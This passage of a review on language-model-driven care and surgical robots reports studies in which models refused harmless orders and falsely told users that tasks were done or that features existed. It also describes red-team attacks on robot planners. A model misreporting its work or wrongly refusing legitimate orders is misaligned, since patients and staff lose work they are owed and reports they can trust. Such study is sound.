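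Telling the models what the objects were didn't restore the refusals. They refused 172 of 210 requests for a written plan involving the can, the power bank and the screwdriver, but none when they had the same list of objects and control of the simulated grippers.

Sun and colleagues found several reasons why models complied with harmful instructions in the records from the physical robot. Sometimes a model misidentified an object. In other cases it identified the object but didn't work out what would happen. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of ammonia and bleach in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. Across 174 runs in which models went along with heating the can, none mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these dangers when answering in text.

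Nakao and Takemoto's models were between these two situations. They wrote structured commands, which is closer to controlling a robot than giving advice, so their violation rates may already reflect part of the drop in refusals. But they worked from a written description of the room and never had to recognise a drug or a patient from a camera image. A robot on a ward might therefore refuse less often than the benchmark suggests.

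Newer models' better scores might not carry over to physical control either. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request in Sun's test but did not refuse in any of its trials on the physical robot. But Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each of five tasks, and other hazards could produce quite different refusal rates.

### Refusing a legitimate order

A robot that refused every instruction would have a violation rate of zero but be useless. Azeem and colleagues count refusing an acceptable task as safe. That is reasonable for making coffee, one of their examples, but wrong for an urgent order on a ward.

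To measure how often models wrongly refuse harmless instructions, Nakao and Takemoto had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of the 270 harmful instructions as a harmless one with a similar structure and length. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless versions, and 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10%. Across all the models, those that refused more harmful instructions didn't generally refuse more harmless ones, but within the Claude and Gemini families they did. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%.

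These figures probably understate the problem for urgent orders. The rewriting rules required instructions to be clearly good for the patient, but in a real emergency people give orders that sound harmful, such as "switch off the pump". The over-refusal rate also leaves out responses where the model did only part of the task or asked for unnecessary confirmation. In an emergency, either could do as much harm as a refusal.

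The two errors would also occur at very different rates. Suppose a ward gives its robot 200 instructions a day and one in every 1,000 is harmful (both numbers are invented), which means one harmful instruction every five days. A robot with the median violation rate for proprietary models would follow a harmful instruction about once every three weeks. If it also had the average over-refusal rate, it would wrongly refuse about 24 instructions a day.

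Most of those 24 refusals would do little harm, because a nurse could fetch the water instead. But staff would learn that the robot's refusals are usually mistaken. If it refused to take one patient's tablets to another, they might rephrase the request until it complied. A single wrong drug can kill a patient, so carrying out a dangerous request could still do more harm than refusing safe ones, even though it happens less often.

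The harm from refusing an instruction depends on what happens while the robot does nothing, so standing still isn't always a safe default. If a nurse holding pressure on a wound asks for more dressings, a refusal means more bleeding or a search for a colleague. If the order is to disconnect a machine, a few seconds to confirm it may be worth taking, unless the machine itself is causing harm. A robot told to ignore an alarm obeys by doing nothing, so refusing that instruction properly means calling for help.

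At home, there may be no nurse to take over when the robot refuses. The model may also give less weight to instructions from disabled users. In a separate test of discrimination, Azeem and colleagues asked an older GPT-3.5 model how much a factory robot should trust different people it works with. The model gave low trust ratings to people described as blind, mute or paralysed. A robot could use such ratings to decide how much weight to give a person's commands. If a care robot did this with similar ratings, it could refuse a reasonable request from a paralysed user that it would accept from a visitor.

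## Checks and stop commands outside the language model

A language model that sometimes refuses reasonable requests and sometimes accepts dangerous ones shouldn't decide alone whether a robot arm moves. Engineers can treat its output as a proposal, which ordinary software with fixed rules accepts or rejects. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a language model proposes and repairs plans for a wheeled robot, and separate programs decide which plans may run. VoiceGuard, the wheelchair arm described at the start, handles a request for a drink in the same way.

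### Five checks before the arm moves

VoiceGuard runs two small speech detectors on a laptop. One detects the wake phrase and then opens an internet connection to the language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The other runs continuously to detect "stop" or "pause". Conversation before the wake phrase never leaves the laptop, which protects the user's privacy and keeps most stray speech away from the model.

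Gemini turns the request into a structured command with six fields. A separate program then applies five checks in order:

1. The function and fields match a fixed list of what the robot supports.
2. The target and destination are present and unambiguous.
3. A trained policy exists for the task, and the task is authorised.
4. The controller is ready, the target is visible and no interruption is active.
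5. Step size, speed and reach stay within set limits.

If the target or destination is missing or ambiguous, the robot asks for clarification. After any other failure, the arm doesn't move. The software logs every command and its outcome.

The request "bring the cup up so I can drink" passes because the target and destination are clear and a trained policy exists for that pair. The policy then receives its standard task sentence instead of the user's words, which is a sensible precaution because such policies can be sensitive to wording.

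The command "Bring that" leads to a clarification question only if Gemini leaves the target open. If Gemini guessed "cup", the second check would find a clear target and let the command through.

The checks offer even less protection when the user says the wake phrase and then speaks to a caregiver. Gemini should then produce no command, but if it mistakes "could you bring me the cup?" for a request to the robot, the resulting command has a supported function, a visible target and a trained policy. The five checks are good at blocking commands that are incomplete, impossible or out of range, but none of them tests whether the user was talking to the robot, so this command can pass them all.

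The fixed task sentence may also leave out conditions that a user adds. If a user says "bring the cup, but keep it away from my laptop", the command has no obvious field for the second part. Passing the whole sentence to the policy might not solve this. *STeP* (2026) tested SmolVLA, the model that VoiceGuard's policies are built on, with extra requirements about where and when to move, and SmolVLA frequently violated them. A robot can violate such a requirement and still complete the task.

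### Understanding the request and delivering the cup

Xiao and Cossovich tested the language and the movement separately. Xiao spoke 60 test utterances, made up of ten phrasings of each of four supported requests and 20 utterances that were ambiguous or not meant for the robot. The system responded correctly to 55, which could mean issuing a command, asking a question or doing nothing. The paper doesn't break down the five errors, even though a needless question takes a few seconds while a wrong command could move the arm towards someone's face.

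The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Most failures were missed grasps, and success varied with lighting and background. If these rates held in daily use and the two kinds of error were independent, about 73% of requests would end as the user intended (55/60 × 16/20). Perfect language understanding would raise that only to 80%. The five checks can't prevent a missed grasp, because they all run before the arm moves.

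The users were laboratory members using trained routines on a fixed tray, and the person who spoke the test utterances had helped design the system. Wheelchair users may phrase requests differently, speak less clearly or sit in a different position. A study with this group was under ethics review when the paper appeared.

### How far the arm travels after "stop"

The stop command bypasses the whole chain. When the detector on the laptop recognises the word, it signals the arm's controller directly, so a lost internet connection or a language model error can't delay it. In 20 tests with the arm approaching its target, it halted every time, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds. This is promising, but 20 tests are too few to rule out occasional misses.

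The delay runs from the end of the word to the last movement of a joint, so it leaves out the time it takes to say "stop". Suppose the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and the word takes 0.4 seconds. The arm then travels

0.25 × (0.4 + 0.21) ≈ 0.15 metres,

or about 15 centimetres, after the user starts to speak. This slightly overstates the distance because the arm slows down before it halts. But the user also has to notice the problem and react. With an assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the total rises to about 23 centimetres, which is more than enough for a cup to hit someone's face. Half of the measured stops also took longer than the median.

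A slower arm would stop in a shorter distance. To stop within 2 centimetres, including its movement during the reaction time, it could move at only 2.2 centimetres per second, so bringing a cup 40 centimetres to the mouth would take 18 seconds. A better compromise is to move quickly at first and slow down only for the last 10 centimetres, which would take about 6 seconds in total.

The stop detector's location also matters. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a robot arm that sends one-second pieces of audio to Whisper over the internet and compares the resulting text with a short list of Korean commands, including an emergency stop. If the user finishes the word at the start of a piece, almost a second may pass before the software sends it. At the same speed, the arm would travel nearly 25 centimetres in that time. The system recognised 94%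 of commands, so it could also miss the word.

### Missed stops and false ones

A missed stop command matters far more than the delay in a successful one. If the user waits one second before repeating the word, the arm moves for about two seconds after the first "stop" and covers half a metre. Repeating the command may not help if noise in the room caused the miss. *Marvin* (2021) reports that a home robot detected its trigger word every time in a quiet setting, but 95% of the time with people talking or with echo. The robot used the word to start a conversation, where missing one in 20 is tolerable, but that rate would be poor for a stop command.

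Designers can make a detector more sensitive, but it will then respond to more words that aren't commands. Making it faster also tends to make it less accurate, because a detector that responds after the first few sounds of "stop" has less information to distinguish it from "stock" or "stopwatch". *Latency Control for Keyword Spotting* (Jose, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this trade-off in voice assistants. Its training method produced 25% fewer false detections than the best existing method at the same delay, so better engineering can ease the trade-off.

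Xiao and Cossovich don't report how often their detector stopped the arm by mistake. A false stop can happen even when the detector recognizes the word correctly, for example if someone on television says "stop" while the arm is carrying soup. Most false stops would do no harm, because an assistive arm is idle for much of the day. But frequent interruptions during meals could persuade a user or carer to switch the detector off.

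A spoken stop is also useless to a person who can't speak at that moment. A user who is choking or has a spoon in their mouth may manage only a noise, and a frightened person may shout "no!" instead of the stop command. An arm near the face could reasonably pause at any loud sound, though this would cause more false stops. Users who can reliably move some part of their body would be better off with a switch that lets the arm move only while they hold it down, so that it stops if they let go for any reason.

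The microphone can also fail, and the arm's controller cannot distinguish a dead microphone from a user who has not asked it to stop, because neither produces a stop signal. *Athena* (2026) describes a rescue robot with a safer arrangement for its wireless stop button. The robot cuts the power if it receives no message from the button's transmitter for 300 milliseconds, so a lost connection stops it. The team switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five settings, including through a building wall, and it worked reliably in all of them. A voice detector could send the arm a similar regular signal, which would reveal a crashed program but not a microphone covered by a blanket.

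### When halting is unsafe

Stopping may be the wrong response when a robot has an instrument inside a patient, although it is almost always right for an arm moving through empty space. If a robot halts while pulling a needle through tissue, the patient's breathing can press the tissue against the stationary needle. If the stop also opens a gripper that is holding a bleeding vessel closed, the bleeding resumes. A feeding robot could stop with the spoon still in the user's mouth.

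The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2005), recognises that interrupting a treatment can itself endanger a patient. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what "stop" should do in each phase. For a robot cutting with electric current, the safest response is probably to switch off the current at once and hold the instrument still. A feeding arm might need to back out slowly the way it came in.

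*NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remotely controlled robot with two kinds of emergency stop. The software stop makes the motors hold the arms in position, and a helper can then press a button on an arm to move that arm by hand. The hardware stop cuts the battery power, which also shuts down the robot's sensors and computer. If a robot had a spoon in someone's mouth, the software stop would be much better than a complete shutdown. But it relies on working software, so the robot would still need the hardware stop in case the software fails.

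### What the emergency-stop standards require

The main standard for emergency stops on machines is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). It defines an emergency stop device as a "manually actuated control device", which excludes a spoken command. iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard's 2006 edition, lists devices such as push buttons, ropes, bars and sometimes foot pedals. The device must latch mechanically, and operating it must physically force the electrical contacts apart, so that it works even if they stick.

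The European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires the stop device to be clearly visible and quickly accessible. A visiting nurse can see where to press a red button, but has no similar cue for which word stops the arm.

| Requirement | Does a spoken stop meet it? |
|---|---|
| A single human action starts it | Yes, if one word is enough |
| A person operates a physical device | No |
| It overrides all other functions | It can, if the signal goes straight to the controller |
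| It is available at all times | No, it depends on the microphone, the noise level and the user's voice |
| The machine stays stopped until someone resets the device by hand | Not with a spoken release |
| It is visible and quickly accessible | Quick to use, but not visible |

Under ISO 13850, a person must reset an emergency stop device deliberately, and the reset must not restart the machine. This rule is easy to break by accident when the reset is a spoken word. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, "STOP" halts the arm and "OKAY" releases it. Both words worked in every trial with three participants. But a carer is likely to ask "okay?" when someone has just shouted "stop", and the question could lift the halt while the person's hand is still trapped.

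The standard also requires that people be able to use the emergency stop without first considering the consequences. This is hard to achieve in surgery, where the right moment to stop depends on what the instrument is holding. Both ISO 13850 and the EU regulation exempt machines for which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. The regulation also allows the emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, which could include moving a spoon away from a person's face.

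A spoken stop can therefore usefully supplement the required emergency stop, but it can't replace it. For a user who cannot move, the compliant button may be less useful than the spoken stop, because only a carer can press it. Such a user needs both a spoken stop and a button within the carer's reach. Neither should be the main protection, since both sets of rules treat emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards.

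### Rules that block an unsafe plan

Other software can reject an unsafe plan before anyone needs to call out a stop command. VoiceGuard checks one command at a time, but many dangers depend on the order of actions. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what may happen and when. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) presents two main forms. Linear temporal logic describes sequences of events, while signal temporal logic describes how measured quantities, such as distances, change over time.

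Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, used linear temporal logic in a system called RoboGuard. One of its rules could be

G(!goto(region_1))

where G means "always" and ! means "not", so the robot must never go to region 1. The designer doesn't have to write this formula. They write general rules in plain language, such as not harming anyone, and a language model combines those rules with the robot's current map to produce the formulas. This model never receives the user's instruction, so a manipulative user can't talk it out of a rule. An ordinary program then goes through the proposed plan action by action and blocks it if it breaks a formula.

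Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a wheeled robot, against deliberate attempts to make the robot's planner behave dangerously. In simulation, it cut the share of unsafe plans that were carried out from over 92% to below 3% and blocked no harmless tasks. The program enforces its formulas exactly, so the remaining failures came from formulas that the language model got wrong or left out. To write the correct formulas, the model sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon.

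The same notation could prevent the misheard cut described earlier, where "left tube" became "right tube" and the right tube had no clips. A first attempt at the rule might be

!cut(right_tube) U clipped(right_tube)

where U means "until": no cutting the right tube until it is clipped. If the plan is to approach the right tube, cut it and return to the starting position, the program accepts the approach. It then reaches a cut with no clipping before it, and rejects the plan before the arm moves.

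This formula has a flaw, because "until" also requires the clipping to happen eventually. It would reject a harmless plan that only moves the camera. The designer needs to add "or never cut it":

(!cut(right_tube) U clipped(right_tube)) | G(!cut(right_tube))

where | means "or". Few surgeons would notice the difference between the two versions, so someone has to test the formulas as carefully as the robot.

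Checks of this kind can block a large share of plans. In *SLoSa* (2026), a robot arm stacked blocks on a desk under stated safety constraints. The checking software rejected 13 of 30 plans from one planner and 11 of 30 from another, and the arm never carried out a rejected plan. The remaining physical failures came from imprecise handling of the blocks.

Rules about measured quantities can also apply during the movement. A feeding arm might have the rule

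G(distance(spoon, eye) ≥ 10 cm)

and measure the distance many times a second. If the readings were 18, 14 and 11 centimetres, the rule would still hold, but with only 1 centimetre to spare. Software that tracks this margin can slow the arm before it breaks the rule. *STeP* describes a system that monitors rules about timing and order throughout a task. Policies such as SmolVLA need an outside monitor for this, because, as *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) points out, existing robot foundation models have no formal mechanism for obeying such constraints while they run.

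### Valid commands in a misread scene

All of these checks rely on the software's description of the world and cannot detect errors in it. If VoiceGuard's camera software misidentified a mug of scalding tea as the cup of water, the command would still contain a supported function, a visible target and a trained policy, so it would pass all five checks and the arm would carry the tea to the user's mouth.

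Temporal logic has the same weakness. The rule about the right tube depends on an accurate report of whether that tube is clipped. If the vision software confuses the two tubes, it will detect the three clips on the left one and report that the right one is clipped. The formula is then satisfied, and the robot cuts an unclipped artery. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes the general point that a formally valid plan can fail to be safe in the sense the user meant when its assumptions about the environment are wrong.

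Checks can also fail when objects are missing from the description. In one RoboGuard test, someone told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so no rule protected anyone, and the robot was free to explore. Once the robot's sensors detected a person, RoboGuard created a rule and blocked the collision. That was soon enough for a wheeled robot crossing a room, but a surgical instrument can cut a hidden blood vessel before any sensor detects the vessel.

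More sensors can reduce these errors. A scale in the tray could distinguish a full cup from an empty one, and a temperature sensor could detect hot tea. For a cut, the most useful independent check is still for the surgeon to look at the marked target, as long as there is time to look properly.

### Force and speed limits

Beneath all of these checks, the robot has limits that apply however it interprets a command. IEC's standard lists restricting a device's output power and the travel of its moving parts among the ways to reduce risk. The EU regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space. Many robot arms also measure the load on each joint and stop when it rises unexpectedly, which usually means the arm has hit something.

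Speed limits are particularly useful because they make other protections more effective. Halving an arm's speed halves the distance it travels after a stop command and cuts collision energy to a quarter. It also gives the user more time to notice that the arm is holding the wrong cup.

Force limits protect against crushing and hard impacts, but not against hot liquid or a blade. Cutting a small duct or artery takes little force, so a limit low enough to prevent a wrong cut would also stop the robot from making the intended one.

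## When a robot says it has done what it has not

Speed limits, force limits and rule checkers apply to a robot's movements, but not to what it tells its user afterwards. An arm that has missed the cup, as in the earlier example, can still announce that the drink is ready, which is only annoying. But if a care robot wrongly announces that the wheelchair's brakes are locked, a user who believes it could fall while standing up. A robot's statements therefore need testing as well as its movements.

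### Four kinds of unreliable statement

| Kind of statement | Example in care | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False capability claim | "I can remind you to take your tablets" | The robot has no reminder function |
| Empty promise | "I'll remind you at two o'clock" | The software has not stored a reminder |
| False completion claim | "I've put your tablets on the table" | The tablets are on the floor |
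| Unsupported reassurance | "The floor is clear, you can get up" | No sensor has checked the floor |

A tester can compare a capability claim with the robot's list of functions before anyone relies on it. A promise is harder to check because the language model may generate "I'll remind you at two" without setting the alarm, even if the robot has a working reminder function. The user can find out only when no reminder comes at two, and someone who needs reminders because of a poor memory may not notice even then.

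A user who can see the table can easily check a robot's claim to have finished a task there, but a user who is blind or in another room has to rely on the robot. If a robot says the floor is clear without checking, that is a fault even when the floor is clear, because the robot would say the same if a cable lay across it. Testers who count only false statements would usually miss this fault, because most floors are clear most of the time.

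### A care robot that could not set reminders

A commercial care app made false claims about its capabilities and empty promises in almost every test. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024), in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, ran the app on Pepper, a humanoid robot. The developer marketed the app to care homes as a way to relieve nursing staff. It offered fitness exercises, games and a conversation mode, in which Pepper turned the user's speech into text, sent it to ChatGPT and spoke the reply. The app had no function for medication reminders.

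Four testers spoke to the robot in German. In the first test, they asked directly for a medication reminder, using five different wordings. If the robot offered to set one, they asked for it to be set for two hours later. Crashes and speech recognition problems ended 16 of the 170 attempts. In all the other 154, the robot said that it could set the reminder and that it had done so.

The second test followed a flow chart that began with a simple question such as "Who are you?" and continued with questions about the functions the robot mentioned. The robot confirmed a reminder in all 28 completed conversations. In 26 conversations, it brought up medication without being asked.

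In the third test, the testers completed 36 free conversations in which they played a care home resident exploring what the robot could do. The robot claimed to have a reminder function in 31 of them and confirmed a medication reminder in 28. In the same 28, it also agreed to remind the user to take ibuprofen together with torasemide, a diuretic, without warning that the two drugs are known to interact.

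The 154 direct requests are weaker evidence than 154 independent trials would be. The testers cleared the conversation only after finishing with each wording, so an early "yes" may have made later ones more likely. In the other two tests, they cleared it after every run, and the robot still confirmed a reminder in 56 of 64 completed conversations. The fault was clearly systematic, but we can't tell from one app and four testers how common it is in other products.

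Ranisch and Haltaufderheide had expected the app to reject these requests, because it typically refused medical questions. It may have accepted them because "remind me to take my pills" resembles a calendar request more than a medical question. The researchers describe the robot's behaviour as deceptive in a sense that doesn't require an intention to mislead. Following the philosopher John Danaher, they distinguish false impressions about the outside world from false impressions about the robot's own abilities. The reminder claims create the second kind, which the user has little chance of spotting by looking around the room.

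The results describe the app in 2024 and may not hold for such products today. ChatGPT's answers changed even during the study. In preliminary tests in August 2024, every version the researchers tried declined reminder requests in English but implied in German that it could set reminders. A few days later, the paid version no longer made this false claim in German. OpenAI's new memory feature then brought the claim back in some test accounts, again only in languages other than English.

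An app can start or stop making a false claim when the language model behind it changes, even if the developer has not changed the app. A care home in Germany would learn little from a test in English, or from a test in German on last year's model. It would need to repeat the test in the residents' language after each model update.

### How often failed tasks end in "done"

Several studies from 2026 measured how often robots that move around or handle objects falsely reported completing a task. None of the tasks was medical, and all the rates come from simulation.

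In the comparison of robot actions described earlier, Bai and colleagues also recorded how each attempt ended. An agent could declare the task complete, give up, or run out of time or turns. A separate program checked the physical result, and the agent did not receive the outcome of that check. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, declared completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts (about 96 of 117), and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9% (about 78 of 110).

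A user doesn't know which attempts failed, so the share of claims that the task was done that were false is more useful to them. This share was 26.0% for Claude Code and 21.8% for Codex.

False claims were less frequent in another benchmark, *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It gave six models 50 tabletop tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. Each task had an unusual rule, such as loading blocks into a box in a particular colour order. The models operated the robot through an on-screen panel with buttons for moving the arms, finishing and giving up. The table gives the outcomes of their failed runs.

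| Model | Declared the task done | Gave up | Reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26% | 73% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 45% | 50% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 56% | 41% | 3% |

GPT-6 Astra ran inside Codex in both studies, yet it claimed success in 71% of its failures in one and 24% in the other. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 82% and 56%. The rate of false claims therefore depends on more than the language model, so a developer can't take it from somebody else's benchmark.

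A third study compared the robot's report on its own work with the actual result. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated household robot put objects on shelves and then swap a mug and a cube. To swap them, it had to put one object down somewhere else first. When the robot finished, the language model wrote a report stating whether the task had succeeded.

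DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in all 306 of its attempts at the swap but succeeded in only 75.5% of them. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4% of its attempts and also overestimated its success. Claude 4 Sonnet made no false claims, but it completed all 16 of its swaps, so there were no failures to misreport. These were 2025 models, and DeepSeek ran in a heavily compressed form that may have made it less accurate.

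Sometimes a model reported that it had completed a task before the robot had started, and then refused to begin. The robot also saved the model's reports and searched them when it got a similar task, so a failed method labelled "success" could guide later attempts. Shaji and colleagues suspect that such labels explain why memory didn't consistently improve the results. A similar error could be worse in a care home if a robot wrote "tablets delivered" in a patient's record, because the next nurse would have no reason to question it.

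### Doing the task and reporting it

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored the physical result and the robot's report separately. They ran 20 models on their test, VIGIL, which has 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. Each model received images from the robot's viewpoint but no message about whether its actions had worked. It had to finish with a report, which a program compared with the true state of the house.

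Completing a task and reporting the result correctly turned out to be quite separate abilities. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the required state in almost the same share of tasks, 40.4% and 39.9%. But Doubao both achieved it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for InternVL.

The model's report contradicted the true state in 54.0% of tasks for GPT-5.4, 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are shares of all tasks, not just failed ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages from the other studies.

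In 125 of the tasks, the robot only had to look at an object and report its state, for example whether a lamp was on or a door was open. A care robot does much the same when someone asks whether the cooker is off. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.4% of these tasks with a correct report, GPT-5.4 72.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 45.6%. A camera image gives the robot a better basis for its answer, but the answer can still be wrong.

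InternVL often made the opposite mistake. It reached the goal in 399 tasks but reported nothing in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving until it ran out of steps. A missing report can also harm a patient, for example if a robot delivers tablets without reporting it and a nurse brings a second dose.

### How much a claim tells the user

Three numbers determine how likely a completion claim is to be true. Let *s* be the robot's success rate, *c*₁ the share of successful attempts after which it claims success, and *c*₀ the share of failed attempts after which it claims success. True claims then make up *s* × *c*₁ of all attempts, and false claims make up (1 − *s*) × *c*₀. The probability that the task succeeded, given that the robot claims it did, is

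P(success given claim) = *s* × *c*₁ / (*s* × *c*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *c*₀).

Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 deliveries, succeeds in 80% of them and always reports its successes, so *s* = 0.8 and *c*₁ = 1. If it also claims success after 82% of its failures, it makes 800 true claims and 164 false ones, and the probability that a claim is true is 800/964, or about 0.83. If it claims success after only 24% of its failures, it makes 48 false claims, and the probability rises to about 0.94.

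A user who knows that the robot succeeds 80% of the time would already be 80% confident before it spoke. With the higher false claim rate, hearing "done" raises that confidence by only three percentage points. If a robot claims success every time, as DeepSeek did in the swap task, hearing "done" does not change the user's confidence.

The 82% and 24% in this example come from different benchmarks, and the 80% success rate is invented. But the assumption that the robot reports all its successes is realistic for the agents that Bai's team tested, because the team's published percentages imply that *c*₁ was about 1 for both.

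If a robot usually fails, many of its claims of success can be false even when it admits most of its failures. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 26% of its runs with the robot and admitted most of its failures. Assuming it declared every success, only about 59% of its claims of success were true. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 27% of its runs and claimed success in 56% of those that failed, so under the same assumption about 40% of its claims were true.

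A robot's claims of success can become more trustworthy even as its false claim rate rises. In a comparison covering three of the six kinds of movement command that Bai's team tested, Claude Code succeeded 57.8% of the time when it issued one action at a time, and claimed success after 71.1% of its failures. When it wrote short programs of several actions, its success rate rose to 75.6% and its false claim rate to 86.4%. By the formula, the probability that a claim was true rose from about 0.66 to 0.78, because Claude Code failed much less often. Users need developers to publish both the success rate and the false claim rate so that they can calculate this probability.

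An average across tasks can also overstate how reliable a robot's claims are when they matter most. A robot might fetch water almost perfectly but often pick up the wrong medicine bottle. If so, "done" is less likely to be true after a request for medicine than the average suggests, so developers should calculate that probability for each kind of task.

### Why models claim success after failing

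A robot might falsely report that it has finished a task because it has no evidence of the failure, because its language model misreads the evidence, or because the model generates "done" as the normal way to end a task, whatever the evidence. The cause matters because a better camera, for instance, would not fix the last of these.

Missing evidence explains only a minority of the false claims in Bai and colleagues' tests. In a new conversation, they gave GPT-6 Astra the last images the agent had received and asked it whether the task had succeeded. They did this for 23 of the 30 tasks, mostly leaving out those whose outcome is hard to see in a final image. GPT-6 Astra recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

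Codex was running GPT-6 Astra as well, so an inability to interpret the images can't explain most of its false claims. In one case, it was asked to line up dominoes so that they would topple one another, and it declared the task complete while noting that one domino had fallen over.

But the judge didn't have the agent's long history of plans and attempts, and its only job was to decide whether the task had succeeded. The experiment can't show which of these differences made it more accurate. If the long history made the agent less accurate, the robot needs a separate checker. If the direct question helped, it might be enough to make the same model answer that question before it can finish.

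A robot can make false claims without misreading images, as Shaji's household robot did. Its language model received text descriptions of the surroundings from the simulator instead of images, and a message after each action indicating whether the action had worked. But the model had to request each new description of the room, so it may have relied on an outdated one.

In VIGIL, most false claims of success came when the robot had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. This was true of 65% to 88% of false claims across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely. The pattern could come from a habit of declaring tasks finished or from badly misjudging the scene, and Chen's team say their test cannot separate the two explanations.

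It is also unclear why GPT-6 Astra made fewer false claims in Liu's benchmark than in Bai's. The tasks in Liu's benchmark were harder for the model, so more of its failures may have been obvious. In one run, the model put a block into a box, couldn't get the block to settle in its cell, and gave up after several attempts to grasp it again. The control panel may also have helped, because it had a visible button for giving up and showed whether each movement had been completed or blocked.

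The agents in Bai's study could also give up and learned when a movement was blocked, so neither feature can explain the gap by itself. An experiment would have to keep the tasks the same and vary only the ways to finish. Liu's team conclude that models making false claims misjudge the camera views, but a count of how runs ended can't establish that. The results from Bai's judge also suggest that it isn't the whole explanation.

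Pepper's promises probably had another cause, since the software had no physical result to misjudge. ChatGPT may have lacked an accurate list of the robot's functions and produced the reply a helpful carer would give. The study recorded only what the robot said, so it can't confirm this.

### Why feedback on single actions does little

One remedy is to tell the model whenever an action fails. Bai's team wrote software that used robot and camera measurements to check each grasp and placement. Its results matched human judgments for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements.

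When Claude Code received the results of these checks, the share of its failures in which it claimed to have completed the task fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. The share fell to 75.0% when the software also retried failed actions automatically. But the success rate stayed at 73.3% with the checks and dropped to 66.7% when retries were added, and only 2 of 32 retries corrected a failed grasp.

The drop in false claims is even less impressive than it looks, because their number barely changed. Each version had 60 attempts, so the percentages correspond to false claims in 14 of 16 failures, 13 of 16 and 15 of 20. With so few failures, the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit, but there is good reason to expect little from such checks, because a task can fail even when every action succeeds. For example, a robot can grasp a cup securely and place it upright on the tray, but the cup may belong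 to another resident.

In VIGIL, Chen's team tested simpler feedback that told the models when an object was too far away to handle and when something blocked the robot's path. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro's false reports fell by 9.2 percentage points, and the share of tasks it both completed and correctly reported rose by 13.0 points. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by only 3.6 points and still occurred in more than half of all tasks.

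Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but the share of tasks it completed and reported correctly rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it more often ran out of steps without reporting anything. Feedback on actions seems to help mainly models whose reports already match the physical result fairly well.

### Checking the final state

A separate check of the final result looks more promising. The judge in Bai's study wasn't part of the robot, but its error rates give a rough idea of what such a check could achieve. On Claude Code's attempts, the judge caught 70.2% of false claims and accepted 95.4% of true ones. At those rates, a check on the 1,000 deliveries in the earlier example would catch about 115 of the 164 false claims and accept about 763 of the 800 true ones.

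At those rates, it would reject about 115 of the false claims and wrongly reject about 37 of the true ones. About 94% of the remaining 812 claims would be true, up from 83%. Someone would need to go and check each of the 152 rejected claims, and would find a real problem about three quarters of the time. This is a much better use of a carer's time than checking every delivery.

The estimate is optimistic for care work because of the tasks the team left out. In one, the robot had to identify an acid among identical beakers, and the judge's final images don't reliably show whether it chose correctly. Medicines pose the same difficulty. A picture of two white tablets in a cup doesn't show that they are the right ones, and a picture of an empty cup doesn't show that the patient swallowed them.

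A checker that uses the same images as the robot has the same blind spots. If the arm hides the cup from the camera, neither the robot nor the checker can see whether it is there. A separate sensor helps more. The tray scale suggested earlier would detect a missing cup whatever the camera shows, and a barcode reader can identify a medicine packet that looks like several others. A nurse is probably still the best check on whether a patient has swallowed a tablet.

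The check should also have more than two possible results. The checker on the four-legged robot described at the start could answer "uncertain", which lets the robot reply truthfully when it can't see the outcome. It could tell the user, "I put a cup on your tray, but I couldn't check whether it's yours."

### Linking replies to measurements and records

Designers can also restrict what a robot says. Software could allow "your cup is on the tray" only after the scale and camera confirm it, and otherwise substitute a weaker sentence about what the robot measured, such as "I opened the gripper over the tray." A reassurance, about the floor for example, would need a recent reading from a suitable sensor. Without one, the robot would answer, "I can't see the floor from here."

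A robot's wording should also show whether an action is under way or finished. The operating-room system that starts its devices while it is still generating its reply could say "switching to the endoscope view" at once and report completion only after the display responds.

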